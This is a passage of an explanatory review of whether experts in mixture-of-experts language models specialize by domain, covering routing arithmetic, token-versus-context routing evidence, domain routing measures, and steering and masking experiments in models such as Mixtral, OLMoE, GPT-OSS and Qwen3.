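# Domain specialization of experts in mixture-of-experts models, and what removing experts does

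## How a mixture-of-experts layer works, and five claims about specialization

In a mixture-of-experts language model, some layers of the neural network contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them run on any given piece of text. This lets a model have a very large number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without using all of them at every step. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the design a common choice and names Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS among the models that use it.

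Researchers disagree about whether experts divide the work by subject, as their name suggests, with one for medicine, another for law and another for code. If they did, a hospital could load only the medical experts onto a small machine, and a developer could remove a capability by deleting the experts responsible for it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the matter as controversial, with some studies reporting experts that favour particular domains (subject areas or kinds of text) and others attributing the choice of expert mainly to the word itself or to grammar. Some of the disagreement arises because "specialization" covers several claims that need different evidence.

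### The feed-forward layer and its replacement

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a vector that represents the token in its context. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, updates these vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, followed by a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width. The block adds the result to the hidden state and passes the sum on.

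Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the layer as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V and interpret it as a kind of memory. Each row of K is a "key" that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of V is a "value" that shifts the prediction of the next token. In the 16-layer model they studied, one key responded to text that ends in a time range, such as opening hours, and another to text about television shows. If feed-forward layers store such patterns, they are a natural place to look for medical or legal knowledge.

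A mixture-of-experts layer has N feed-forward networks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer layer has one. The experts usually share a design but have separate parameters. A router, usually a single matrix, scores the experts for each token and picks the k with the highest scores. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse form of this layer, with up to thousands of experts, in recurrent networks, an older architecture for text. Later work used it in transformers.

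### One token, step by step

Let x be the hidden state that enters the layer. (In practice the layer works on a normalized copy of it.) The router holds one row of weights, wᵢ, for each expert, and the score of expert i is the product sᵢ = wᵢ·x. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The router keeps the k experts with the largest values. Call that set T. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

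$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

Take four experts, k = 2, and a hidden state of only two numbers, x = (1, 2). The router's weights are made up.

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Softmax | Picked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.237 | yes |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.087 | no |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.032 | no |

Suppose expert 1 returns (3, 1) for this token and expert 2 returns (−1, 2). Experts 3 and 4 do not run. The layer's output is 0.644 × (3, 1) + 0.237 × (−1, 2), or about (1.69, 1.12). The block adds this output to the hidden state it started from, which gives (2.69, 3.12).

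Models differ in whether the chosen experts' weights sum to 1. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a layer that uses the original weights, which in the example are 0.644 and 0.237 and sum to 0.881. Yoon and colleagues describe a layer that picks the top k experts and then applies the softmax to their scores alone. This raises the weights to 0.731 and 0.269 and the output to about (1.92, 1.27). The chosen experts and the direction of the output stay the same, but the output is larger.

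If expert 1 is excluded, the router moves down its ranking and sends the token to experts 2 and 3. Whether the prediction gets worse depends on how well expert 3 can replace expert 1, which also matters for much of the later evidence.

The router chooses experts separately for each token. A token with hidden state (−2, 1) would get the scores −4, 0.5, −2.5 and 2 from the same router and go to experts 4 and 2. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and its own experts, so the choice is also new at every layer, and expert 12 in one layer has no connection with expert 12 in the next. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight experts per token in each of 48 layers, so a sentence of twenty tokens involves 960 separate choices of eight. No router receives a whole question and passes it to a specialist. The same word can also go to different experts in different contexts, because the hidden state depends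 on the context as well as on the token, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains. A "medical expert" in such a model would have to be a set of experts spread over many layers.

### Shared experts and parameter counts

Many models add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router's scores. The layer's output then has another term:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i \, E_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} E^{\text{shared}}_j(x)$$

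Here nₛ is the number of shared experts. The experts that the router chooses among are called routed experts. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) justify the split in *DeepSeekMoE* by arguing that tokens of every kind need some common knowledge, and that without a shared expert, several routed experts may each learn their own copy of it. A shared expert can hold that knowledge once and leave the routed experts free to differ.

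Dai and colleagues also split each expert into smaller ones and let the router pick proportionally more of them, which leaves the amount of computation unchanged. Splitting each of 16 experts into four and picking eight instead of two raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4,426,165,368. They expected the smaller experts to separate different kinds of knowledge more cleanly. Large models have since moved in this direction. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 routed experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2.

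Shazeer and colleagues observed that, during training, a router with no balancing constraint tends to keep choosing the same few experts, because those experts get more training, improve faster, and so receive even more tokens. Most developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly. This penalty can also affect whether experts specialize by domain.

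Most experts are not used for any one token, so a mixture-of-experts model has both a total parameter count and an active parameter count, which includes only the parameters used to process one token. Yoon and colleagues list both counts for four open models that appear repeatedly in research on specialization.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Picked per token | Shared experts |
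|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 2.4 billion | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1.3 billion | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |

The experts account for most of the gap between total and active parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the parameter counts for a model with 31.75 billion parameters. It has 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 routed experts of 9,977,856 parameters and one shared expert twice that size. Together the experts hold 29.8 billion parameters, about 94 percent of the model. Each token uses six routed experts and the shared expert in each layer, which amounts to 1.8 billion active expert parameters. The idle experts still take up memory, since any of them may be needed for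 the next token. This memory use is the practical motive for expert pruning, the permanent deletion of experts.

### Where the expectation of domain experts comes from

The idea is older than mixture-of-experts language models. When one network is trained on several subtasks, what it learns for one disturbs what it has learned for another. To address this, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a set of "expert" networks and a gating network, the ancestor of the router, that decides which expert handles each case. When the output is wrong, the correction mainly changes the expert responsible.

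They tested this on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each recording reduced to two acoustic measurements. The vowels form two pairs, and the two vowels in each pair are easy to confuse. During training, some experts came to concentrate on one pair and some on the other, though nobody had assigned them to either. The mixtures reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks (1,124 against 2,209 for the smaller versions) and had the same accuracy on new speakers, 90 percent. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1993) called the principle by its familiar name, divide and conquer, which means splitting a complex problem into simpler ones and combining their solutions.

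Lasy and colleagues describe, and then dispute, a picture in which one expert handles medical text, another mathematics and another storytelling. The 1991 work supports this picture less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Its vowel task had an obvious division for the gating network to find, and the mixture was the entire model. Jacobs and colleagues also made their experts compete. They required each expert to produce the whole answer by itself, and they rejected a training error computed on a blend of the experts' outputs because it led the experts to cooperate and tended to involve many of them in each case. A modern layer blends the outputs of its k experts, and dozens of further layers then rework the result. The usual training objective rewards correct prediction of the next token and an even load across experts, and it has no term for domains. Experts may still come to follow domains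 if that helps prediction, but the design does not guarantee it.

### Five claims about specialization

Statements such as "this model has medical experts" can mean any of five things.

| Claim | What it asserts of a set of experts | What a researcher would do |
|---|---|---|
| Routing preference | The experts receive a larger share of medical tokens than of other tokens | Count the router's choices on text from several domains |
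| Functional specialization | What the experts compute, and not only what they receive, is particular to medicine | Examine their outputs and the effect on predictions |
| Sufficiency | Keeping only these experts preserves medical performance | Remove all the others and test on medicine |
| Necessity | Removing these experts destroys medical performance | Remove them and test on medicine |
| Selectivity | Removing these experts harms medicine much more than other domains | Remove them and test on every domain |

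Removing experts can mean pruning them or masking them. Masking leaves the experts in place but prevents the router from choosing them at run time. Both methods require deciding which experts count as medical, usually by scoring them on a sample of text called the calibration data.

Some of the five claims can be true of a model while others are false, as a hypothetical example illustrates. The model has 64 routed experts, treated here as a single layer for simplicity. It answers 70 percent of the questions correctly on a medical exam and on a law exam, both with four options per question.

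Expert 12 processes numbers followed by units, and it does the same work on a dose in medical text as on "250 g flour" in a recipe. Because medical text contains many doses, the expert receives 30 percent of the medical tokens and 3 percent of the legal ones, a strong routing preference. The routing counts would look the same if the expert stored pharmacology, so they can't show on their own whether it specializes in medicine or in measurements.

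Suppose instead that expert 12 and eleven others are functionally specialized in medicine. Given a list of symptoms, they raise the probability of the right diagnosis. A researcher removes all the other experts, and the model's medical score falls to 30 percent. The model may still have the medical knowledge, but the twelve experts are not sufficient without the ones that process negation or interpret the question.

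The model does better with a larger set of twenty experts, scoring 69 percent on medicine when only those are kept. When the researcher restores the model and removes the same twenty, it still scores 68 percent, because the router moves down its ranking and sends the medical tokens to the other 44 experts, which can do the same work. The twenty are therefore sufficient but not necessary for that performance. Similarly, removing a single expert that receives most of the medical tokens can do the model no harm if other experts store the same knowledge. Dai and colleagues call this duplication knowledge redundancy.

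In a version of the model without the duplicates, removing the twenty experts lowers the medical score to 25 percent, the same as guessing, so they are necessary for the medical exam. But the law score also drops, from 70 to 28 percent, because some of the twenty match an answer to its letter, a skill both exams require. Anyone who tested only medicine would report that they had found the medical experts. The same pattern could also appear if experts that hold medical knowledge also hold legal knowledge, which Dai and colleagues call knowledge hybridity. If the effect were selective, removing the experts would lower the medical score to 25 percent but leave the law score at about 68 percent.

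A claim can also hold when the one before it fails. In a model with enough redundancy, twenty randomly chosen experts might be sufficient for medicine even if medical text isn't routed to them more often than other text. If removing some experts lowers the medicine score from 70 to 60 percent and leaves the law score unchanged, the effect is selective, but those experts were not necessary for medicine. The number of experts removed also matters, since almost any 60 of the 64 experts would be necessary for almost any task. A score after removal therefore means little unless it is compared with the score after removing the same number of experts at random.

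## Routing by token identity and grammar

The simplest way to look for a routing preference is to run text through a model and record which experts the router picks. Early studies that did this mostly found experts for words, punctuation and grammar, not subjects. This supports the claim that the token influences the router's choice more than the subject of the text does. Some researchers went further and claimed that token identity (which vocabulary entry the token is) determines the choice regardless of the surrounding text.

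### Experts for punctuation, verbs and blanks

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, inspected the router's choices by hand. Their 4.1-billion-parameter model had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. Each had six mixture-of-experts layers with 32 experts per layer. They trained the model to fill gaps in text. The encoder received a sentence such as "I went to ___ to buy ___", with a special blank token in each gap, and the decoder had to produce the missing words, each preceded by the matching blank token.

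In every encoder layer, at least one expert concentrated on the blank tokens. One expert received mostly verbs ("died", "falling", "identified", "fell"). Others received mostly punctuation, articles and conjunctions, proper names, numbers, or words for colour and position such as "dark", "upper" and "yellow". None of these categories is a subject area. Zoph and colleagues picked the examples from among many experts with no clear pattern, so the list shows that such experts exist but not that they are typical.

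For the blank tokens they also measured how widely the router spread them, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{32} q_i \ln q_i$$

where qᵢ is the share of blank tokens that expert i receives. A perfectly even spread over 32 experts gives ln 32, about 3.5, and e to the power H gives a rough effective number of experts. In the encoder the entropy was 2.2 at the first of the six layers and 1.2 at the last, equivalent to about nine experts and about three. In the decoder it was 3.4 at every layer, equivalent to 30 of the 32.

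Zoph and colleagues saw no meaningful specialization in the decoder. They suspect the training task was the cause, because the decoder's tokens came in smaller groups (456, against 2,048 in the encoder) and more of them were blanks, which left less variety to divide among the experts. Most current language models have only a decoder, but they train on ordinary running text, so this result does not directly apply to them.

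A second version of the model was trained on multilingual text. Its experts handled English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens together rather than dividing them by language, and one expert received both "for" and "pour". These two tokens have a similar grammatical function, so the router had learned something more general than a list of vocabulary entries. The absence of language experts may be due more to the training rule than to what suits the model. The load-balancing loss was applied within groups of two to four sequences, which usually contained only a few languages, and this pushed every expert to accept tokens from each of those languages.

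### Mixtral and OpenMoE

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialize in a subject. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, each with eight experts, and every layer routes each token to two of them. They ran the model on held-out text from the Pile, a large corpus labeled by source, such as ArXiv papers, GitHub code or Wikipedia. At the first layer, a middle layer and the last, they measured how the tokens from each source were distributed among the eight experts. A biology expert would have received much more than an eighth of the assignments for PubMed abstracts and less than an eighth for philosophy papers.

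Jiang and colleagues found no expert that specialized in a domain. The distributions of tokens across experts were very similar for ArXiv papers, PubMed abstracts and philosophy papers at all three layers they examined. Only DM Mathematics, a synthetic set of mathematics text, differed slightly. When they coloured sample texts by each token's first-choice expert, the patterns were syntactic. The pieces of "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the pieces of "Question" in English. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, most noticeably at the first and last layers.

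They also counted how often two neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert. Random assignment would give 12.5 percent.

| Source | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| GitHub | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| PubMed abstracts | 14.2% | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 23.6% | 25.3% |

Neighbouring tokens are usually different vocabulary entries, so a router that used token identity alone would not tend to send them to the same expert. At the first layer, Mixtral's router rarely does. At the middle layer, it does so about twice as often as random routing would, which suggests that it responds there to something the neighbours share, such as a phrase or a passage. This is only weak evidence, because uneven use of the experts would also raise the rate.

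In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that token identity determines routing, which they called context-independent specialization. According to the summary by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Xue and colleagues tracked routing across texts that differed in topic, language and task. They found no coherent pattern by any of these, but they did find specialization in particular tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs. If context plays no part, the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about loans, and a domain can affect routing only through its vocabulary.

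A router of that kind could still work well. Zoph and colleagues cite 2021 research in which a model that used a fixed random rule instead of a learned router remained competitive. They leave open why learned specialization seems to matter so little.

These models may not be representative, for two reasons. First, Olson and colleagues suggest that 8 to 32 experts may be too few to develop fine distinctions. Each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, far more than a narrow subject could account for. Second, Wang and colleagues treat Mixtral as an exception among published models. They attribute its weak specialization to sparse upcycling, which initializes the experts as copies of one trained feed-forward network, but they do not test this explanation.

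### The Pile test on a newer model

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, which picks four of 32 experts per layer. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile, including scientific, legal, code and web text, and examined layers 4, 12 and 20 of 24. For each expert E and each source u they computed a preference:

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)}$$

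The numerator is the share of the expert's tokens that come from the source, and the denominator is the source's share of the whole corpus. A value of 1 means the expert receives tokens from that source in the same proportion as they appear in the corpus.

Suppose 800,000 of the 10 million tokens come from GitHub, so p(u) is 0.08. If the load is even, each expert processes 4/32 of all tokens, or 1.25 million. An expert that receives 100,000 GitHub tokens has a GitHub share of 8 percent and a preference of 1. With 300,000, its share is 24 percent and its preference is 3. If the same four experts processed every GitHub token, each would have a share of 64 percent and a preference of 8, and the other 28 would have a preference of 0. With an even load, the average preference over the 32 experts is always 1, so the evidence of specialization is the spread of the values.

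In GPT-OSS-20B, the experts' preferences for sources cluster tightly around 1 at all three layers, and for most pairs of expert and source the value is at or below the corpus rate. Dedicated experts would produce mostly values near 0 and a few very high ones, but this pattern does not appear. Mixtral's result is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of one model with eight large experts.

Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the test could miss specialization if the relevant domains cut across the Pile's sources or are defined by syntax. Some individual experts have sharp peaks on GitHub or ArXiv, which are easy to overlook in a plot of all the pairs together. Indentation tokens could by themselves produce a peak on GitHub, so the peaks do not show what those experts compute. The experts may still have real preferences for some domains without being exclusive to them. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff,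 Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports high specialization in the routing of its own model.

### The same word in different contexts

Comparing expert use across corpora cannot separate the effect of a token from the effect of its context, because both change with the corpus. Wang and colleagues kept the token fixed by placing the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context, and recorded which experts GPT-OSS-20B used at each layer. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. The result was similar for a six-token sentence placed in an everyday context and in a medical one.

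The model's structure makes this plausible. A token enters as an embedding, a vector that depends only on the token's identity. The hidden state that reaches the first router has passed through one self-attention layer, but the embedding still dominates it. By the middle of the network, many more layers have added context, and routing changes with that context.

The demonstration covers only one word and one sentence in one model, and Wang and colleagues present it as a picture without overlap figures. One clear counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that token identity always determines routing. Wang and colleagues believe that Xue and colleagues found context-independent routing because OpenMoE had not trained for long enough. This is a conjecture, since they compared only finished models and did not follow one model through training to check whether the influence of context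 grows. Differences in size, design or training data could also explain the disagreement.

Olson and colleagues ran a larger experiment on six models, two each from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama-4 families. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as "carry" in a sentence about carrying camping gear and in one about sound that carries over water. They tested whether the router picks more of the same experts when the sense is the same.

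Two random selections also overlap by chance, and more so in a model with few experts. If a router picks k of N experts, two random selections share k²/N on average. Olson and colleagues therefore corrected the observed number of shared experts, o:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

A score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means identical selections. Mixtral picks two of eight experts, so two selections that share one expert score (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 picks eight of 256, and two selections that share four experts, also half, score 0.48 because much less overlap is expected by chance.

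In all six models the score was higher when the sense was the same, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The difference was largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size, but it was small, averaging at most about 0.06 on a scale where the distance from chance to identity is 1. In the Mixtral models the overlap was roughly 0.7 or more whichever sense the word had. Most routing choices therefore depend on the token, and only a few change with its meaning.

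Even that small effect may overstate how much the router responds to word sense. Sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to resemble each other in topic and grammar, so the router may be responding to those similarities instead. The prompts also asked the model to define the target word, which may bring out its meaning more strongly than ordinary text would.

A companion experiment replaced one word in a sentence with either a near-synonym or a word with a different meaning. For example, "glorious", describing a show, became "splendid" or "notable". In all six models, the near-synonyms shared more experts with the original word than the other replacements did. This is evidence that the routers do not treat vocabulary entries as unrelated labels. It is weaker evidence that routing depends on context, because synonyms usually have similar embeddings before the model processes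 any context.

Olson and colleagues also examined DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in a simulated laboratory, but this evidence is weaker. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, on 200,000 tokens at layer 7. One feature responded to "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which they interpret as a pattern of doubt, and these tokens tended to go to the same few experts. Expert 136 is among the five most frequent experts for eight of the ten tokens they list for this feature. But it is also among the top five for all ten tokens listed for an unrelated feature, whose strongest examples include "combining" and "formatted", so it may simply be used often across all tokens. Without each expert's overall rate of use, the lists cannot establish that experts specialize in styles of reasoning.

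### How much the token decides at each depth

Lasy and colleagues measured how well token identity predicts routing. They counted which experts GPT-OSS-20B picked for each vocabulary entry in one body of text, then used the counts to predict the router's choices on other text. A second predictor used the current and previous tokens. A third used features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the hidden state, which encodes both the token and its context.

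They scored each predictor by F1, which combines the share of predicted choices that were correct with the share of actual choices that were predicted. A perfect predictor scores 1. A rule that predicted all 32 experts for every token would score about 0.22 if the load were spread evenly across experts.

| Prediction from | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
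| Current token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Current and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| Features of the hidden state | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

At layer 4, the current token alone predicts the router's choice nearly as well as the hidden-state features do. By layer 12, the token's score falls to slightly above that of the trivial rule, while the hidden-state score rises to 0.730. Adding the previous token helps only modestly at every layer, so most of the information the middle routers use must come from further back in the text or from combinations that pair counts miss. The hidden-state score is low at layer 16 probably because the autoencoder reproduced the hidden states least accurately there.

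The token regains some predictive power after layer 12, so the influence of context does not simply grow from layer to layer. This fits with Olson and colleagues' finding that word sense has a stronger effect in middle layers, and with Jiang and colleagues' observation that indentation is routed most regularly at the first and last layers. The balance between token and context also varies between models. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the current token still scores 0.564 at layer 11 of 16, against 0.740 for the hidden-state features, although that model also picks one expert in eight.

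Token identity alone therefore does not determine routing, at least in current models. It dominates in the early layers, but context has more influence deeper in the network, most strongly around the middle. Context can mean a word's sense, its grammatical role or the phrase around it, as well as the document's subject, so its influence on the router does not by itself show routing by domain.

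## Routing differences between domains

In several models, the share of tokens an expert receives differs between domains, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### Domain and vocabulary specialization

Muennighoff and colleagues defined two measures for OLMoE-1B-7B, whose router picks 8 of 64 experts per token. The domain specialization of an expert is the share of a domain's tokens for which the router picks that expert:

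$$\text{domain specialization}(E, D) = \frac{n_{E,D}}{n_D}$$

Here n_D is the number of tokens from domain D, and n_{E,D} is the number of those that expert E receives. Vocabulary specialization is computed the same way for a single vocabulary entry, as the share of all its occurrences that E receives.

If a router sent each token to k of N experts, spreading tokens evenly and ignoring their content, each expert would receive k/N of the tokens. This uniform baseline is 8/64, or 12.5 percent, for OLMoE and 2/8, or 25 percent, for Mixtral. Muennighoff and colleagues found that many OLMoE experts received well above or below the baseline share of tokens from particular sources, such as arXiv and GitHub, while Mixtral's experts stayed close to their baseline. *MoE Lens* (2026) uses the same 12.5 percent line in its plots of OLMoE's routing by domain.

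An expert that the router picks for 30 percent of the tokens in every source is far from the baseline but has no domain preference. Lasy and colleagues corrected for this in GPT-OSS-20B by computing each expert's preference as its domain specialization divided by its share of all tokens.

The vocabulary measure helps detect experts like the hypothetical one for numbers and units, which received more medical text only because of the tokens that text contains. Suppose an expert receives 90 percent of all backslashes and 10 percent of all other tokens. It receives 26 percent of the tokens in physics papers where backslashes make up a fifth of the tokens, but only about 11 percent on web pages where they make up 1 percent.

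### The effect of the training method

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two 16-billion-parameter models trained with different load-balancing methods. One used a load-balancing loss. The other instead used a bias on each expert's score, adjusted when the expert received too many or too few tokens. The report measures each expert's load, relative to an even load, on several parts of the Pile and finds larger differences between domains in the model trained without the loss. How strongly routing differs between domains therefore depends partly on the balancing method.

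*ReMoE* (2024) reports a similar contrast between two routing rules, tested in small models with eight experts per layer. One model had an ordinary router that picks the top k experts. The other used ReLU routing, which runs every expert whose score is above zero, so the number of active experts varies between tokens. With the ordinary router, most experts received roughly the same share of tokens from every source. With ReLU routing, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange, and a much smaller share from the other sources. These three sources have little subject matter in common, but all contain a lot of code or LaTeX, so this expert may specialize in formal notation.

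### A direct search for domain experts

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for domain experts and tested them by increasing their weight. They began by finding the tokens in a question that matter most to the model. For each token, they multiplied its embedding, entry by entry, by the gradient of the prediction loss, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in the embedding. The length of the resulting vector is the token's importance. They labelled the most important tokens "domain-specific" and the rest "common", with a cutoff that put between 15 and 50 percent of tokens in the first group. Each expert then gets a score:

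$$g(E) = P(E \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid E) - P(\text{common} \mid E)\big]$$

An expert's score in a domain is the share of the domain's tokens that the router sends to it, multiplied by the difference between the shares of those tokens that are important and unimportant. If an expert receives 40 percent of the mathematics tokens and 60 percent of those are important, it scores 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08.

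Do and colleagues applied this to ten models with between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. In each model, they multiplied the router weight of the highest-scoring expert by 3. They then tested the model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options. All ten models improved, by 3 to 45 percent, and they concluded that each model contains at least one expert for mathematics.

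The score alone cannot support this conclusion, because it doesn't compare mathematics with another domain. A token counts as domain-specific if it matters to the model's predictions in mathematics, so "not" or "which" could qualify. An expert that handles such words might also score 0.08 on law questions. Another flaw in the formula is that the bracket is negative on average when fewer than half the tokens count as important, and a negative bracket gives higher scores to experts that the router rarely picks.

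The improvement after steering is evidence about what the experts contribute, but Do and colleagues did not boost a randomly chosen expert for comparison or test the mathematics expert on law questions. The gain could therefore come from an expert that helps with exam questions in general, or from almost any change to the routing.

They also steered larger sets, usually about 1 percent of a model's experts, in mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry. They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning and with RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts associated with written reasoning rather than with a particular subject. The table gives average accuracy over the four subjects on MMLU-Pro.

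| Model | Unmodified | Domain steering | RICE | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 66.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.4% | 67.1% | 61.0% | 60.5% |

Domain steering has the highest average for every model. Its largest gain, in GPT-OSS-120B, comes mostly from chemistry, where accuracy rises from 50.2 to 79.2 percent. But RICE reaches 78.0 percent in chemistry and fine-tuning reaches 79.8, so most of that gain doesn't require identifying chemistry experts. This suggests the unmodified model had a general problem with these questions.

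The biology results for GPT-OSS-20B raise further doubts. Steering the 20 top-scoring experts raised accuracy from 76.4 to 78.7 percent, but steering only the top 5 or top 10 lowered it to about 73.5 percent. If the highest scores identified biology experts, boosting the top few should have helped. A multiplier of 0.1, which should weaken the 20 experts instead of strengthening them, also raised accuracy, to 77.0 percent. Do and colleagues use the best result from this search in their main comparison, so they appear to have chosen the settings on the same questions they used to report the gain.

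A second set of tests, labelled "non-target domains", covers the same subjects at a harder level. It consists of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Steering the experts chosen on MMLU-Pro raised average GPQA accuracy by 4.8 to 27.1 points in the four models. This is evidence that the effect carries over to new questions in a subject, although some of the individual gains are tiny. The biology scores move in steps of about 5.3 points, which implies 19 questions, so each of the two Qwen models gained only one correct answer in biology. None of these tests shows that a steered expert helps its own domain more than others.

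### Language as a domain

Languages make a clearer test of routing differences than subjects, since translations of one text differ in language but not in topic. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used such parallel text to study Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded how often the router picked each expert for each layer and language, then compared these distributions between languages.

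Related languages and languages with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Japanese and Chinese, had similar routing. Routing similarity between languages was highest in the middle layers and fell towards both ends of the network.

Chen and colleagues then separated language-exclusive experts from shared ones. If p is the share of a language's tokens that an expert receives, they computed

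$$W^{(\ell)} = \frac{p^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p^{(\ell')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the languages in the study. An expert is exclusive to language ℓ if W exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, an expert that receives 40 percent of Swahili tokens and 5 percent of the tokens in each of nine other languages has a W of 0.40/0.85, or 0.47, for Swahili. An expert with no preference among the ten languages would have a W of 0.1 for each.

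Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle layers. English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most. Bengali and Swahili, which have little training data, also had many, while German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic had very few. Chen and colleagues suggest that these six languages do well because they share experts with English and Chinese.

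The choice of languages may account for part of this pattern. An expert that serves French and Spanish equally can't have a W above 0.5 for either, so it may count as shared even if it receives no English or Chinese. Swahili has no close relative in the study, so an expert can more easily qualify as exclusive to Swahili.

Chen and colleagues also masked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle and late layers separately, and tested the model on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

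| Experts masked | Accuracy before | Early layers masked | Middle layers masked | Late layers masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.4% |

Each row gives the accuracy in the language whose experts were masked. Masking Swahili's early experts lowered accuracy by 48 points in Swahili and by an average of 1.6 points in the other seven languages. In a case study with Chinese, masking the early experts made the model misunderstand the question, and masking the late experts made it mix languages in its answer.

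English had many exclusive experts but lost less than one point when they were masked in early layers. Even within one model, then, the router can favour experts for a domain that barely needs them. The Swahili result is strong evidence that some experts matter much more to one domain than to others, but it may not extend to subjects such as law, because subjects share much of their vocabulary and languages don't. Swahili's exclusive experts mattered most in early layers, where token identity has the most influence on the router.

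### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that the router uses in every domain. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. They ran the questions through OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each input, except where they state otherwise. They averaged the weights within each domain and ranked the experts. An expert became a candidate for the "standing committee" if it was among the top k in more than 80 percent of domains (at least eight of the nine). They kept the candidates with the best combinations of a high average rank and little variation in rank between domains.

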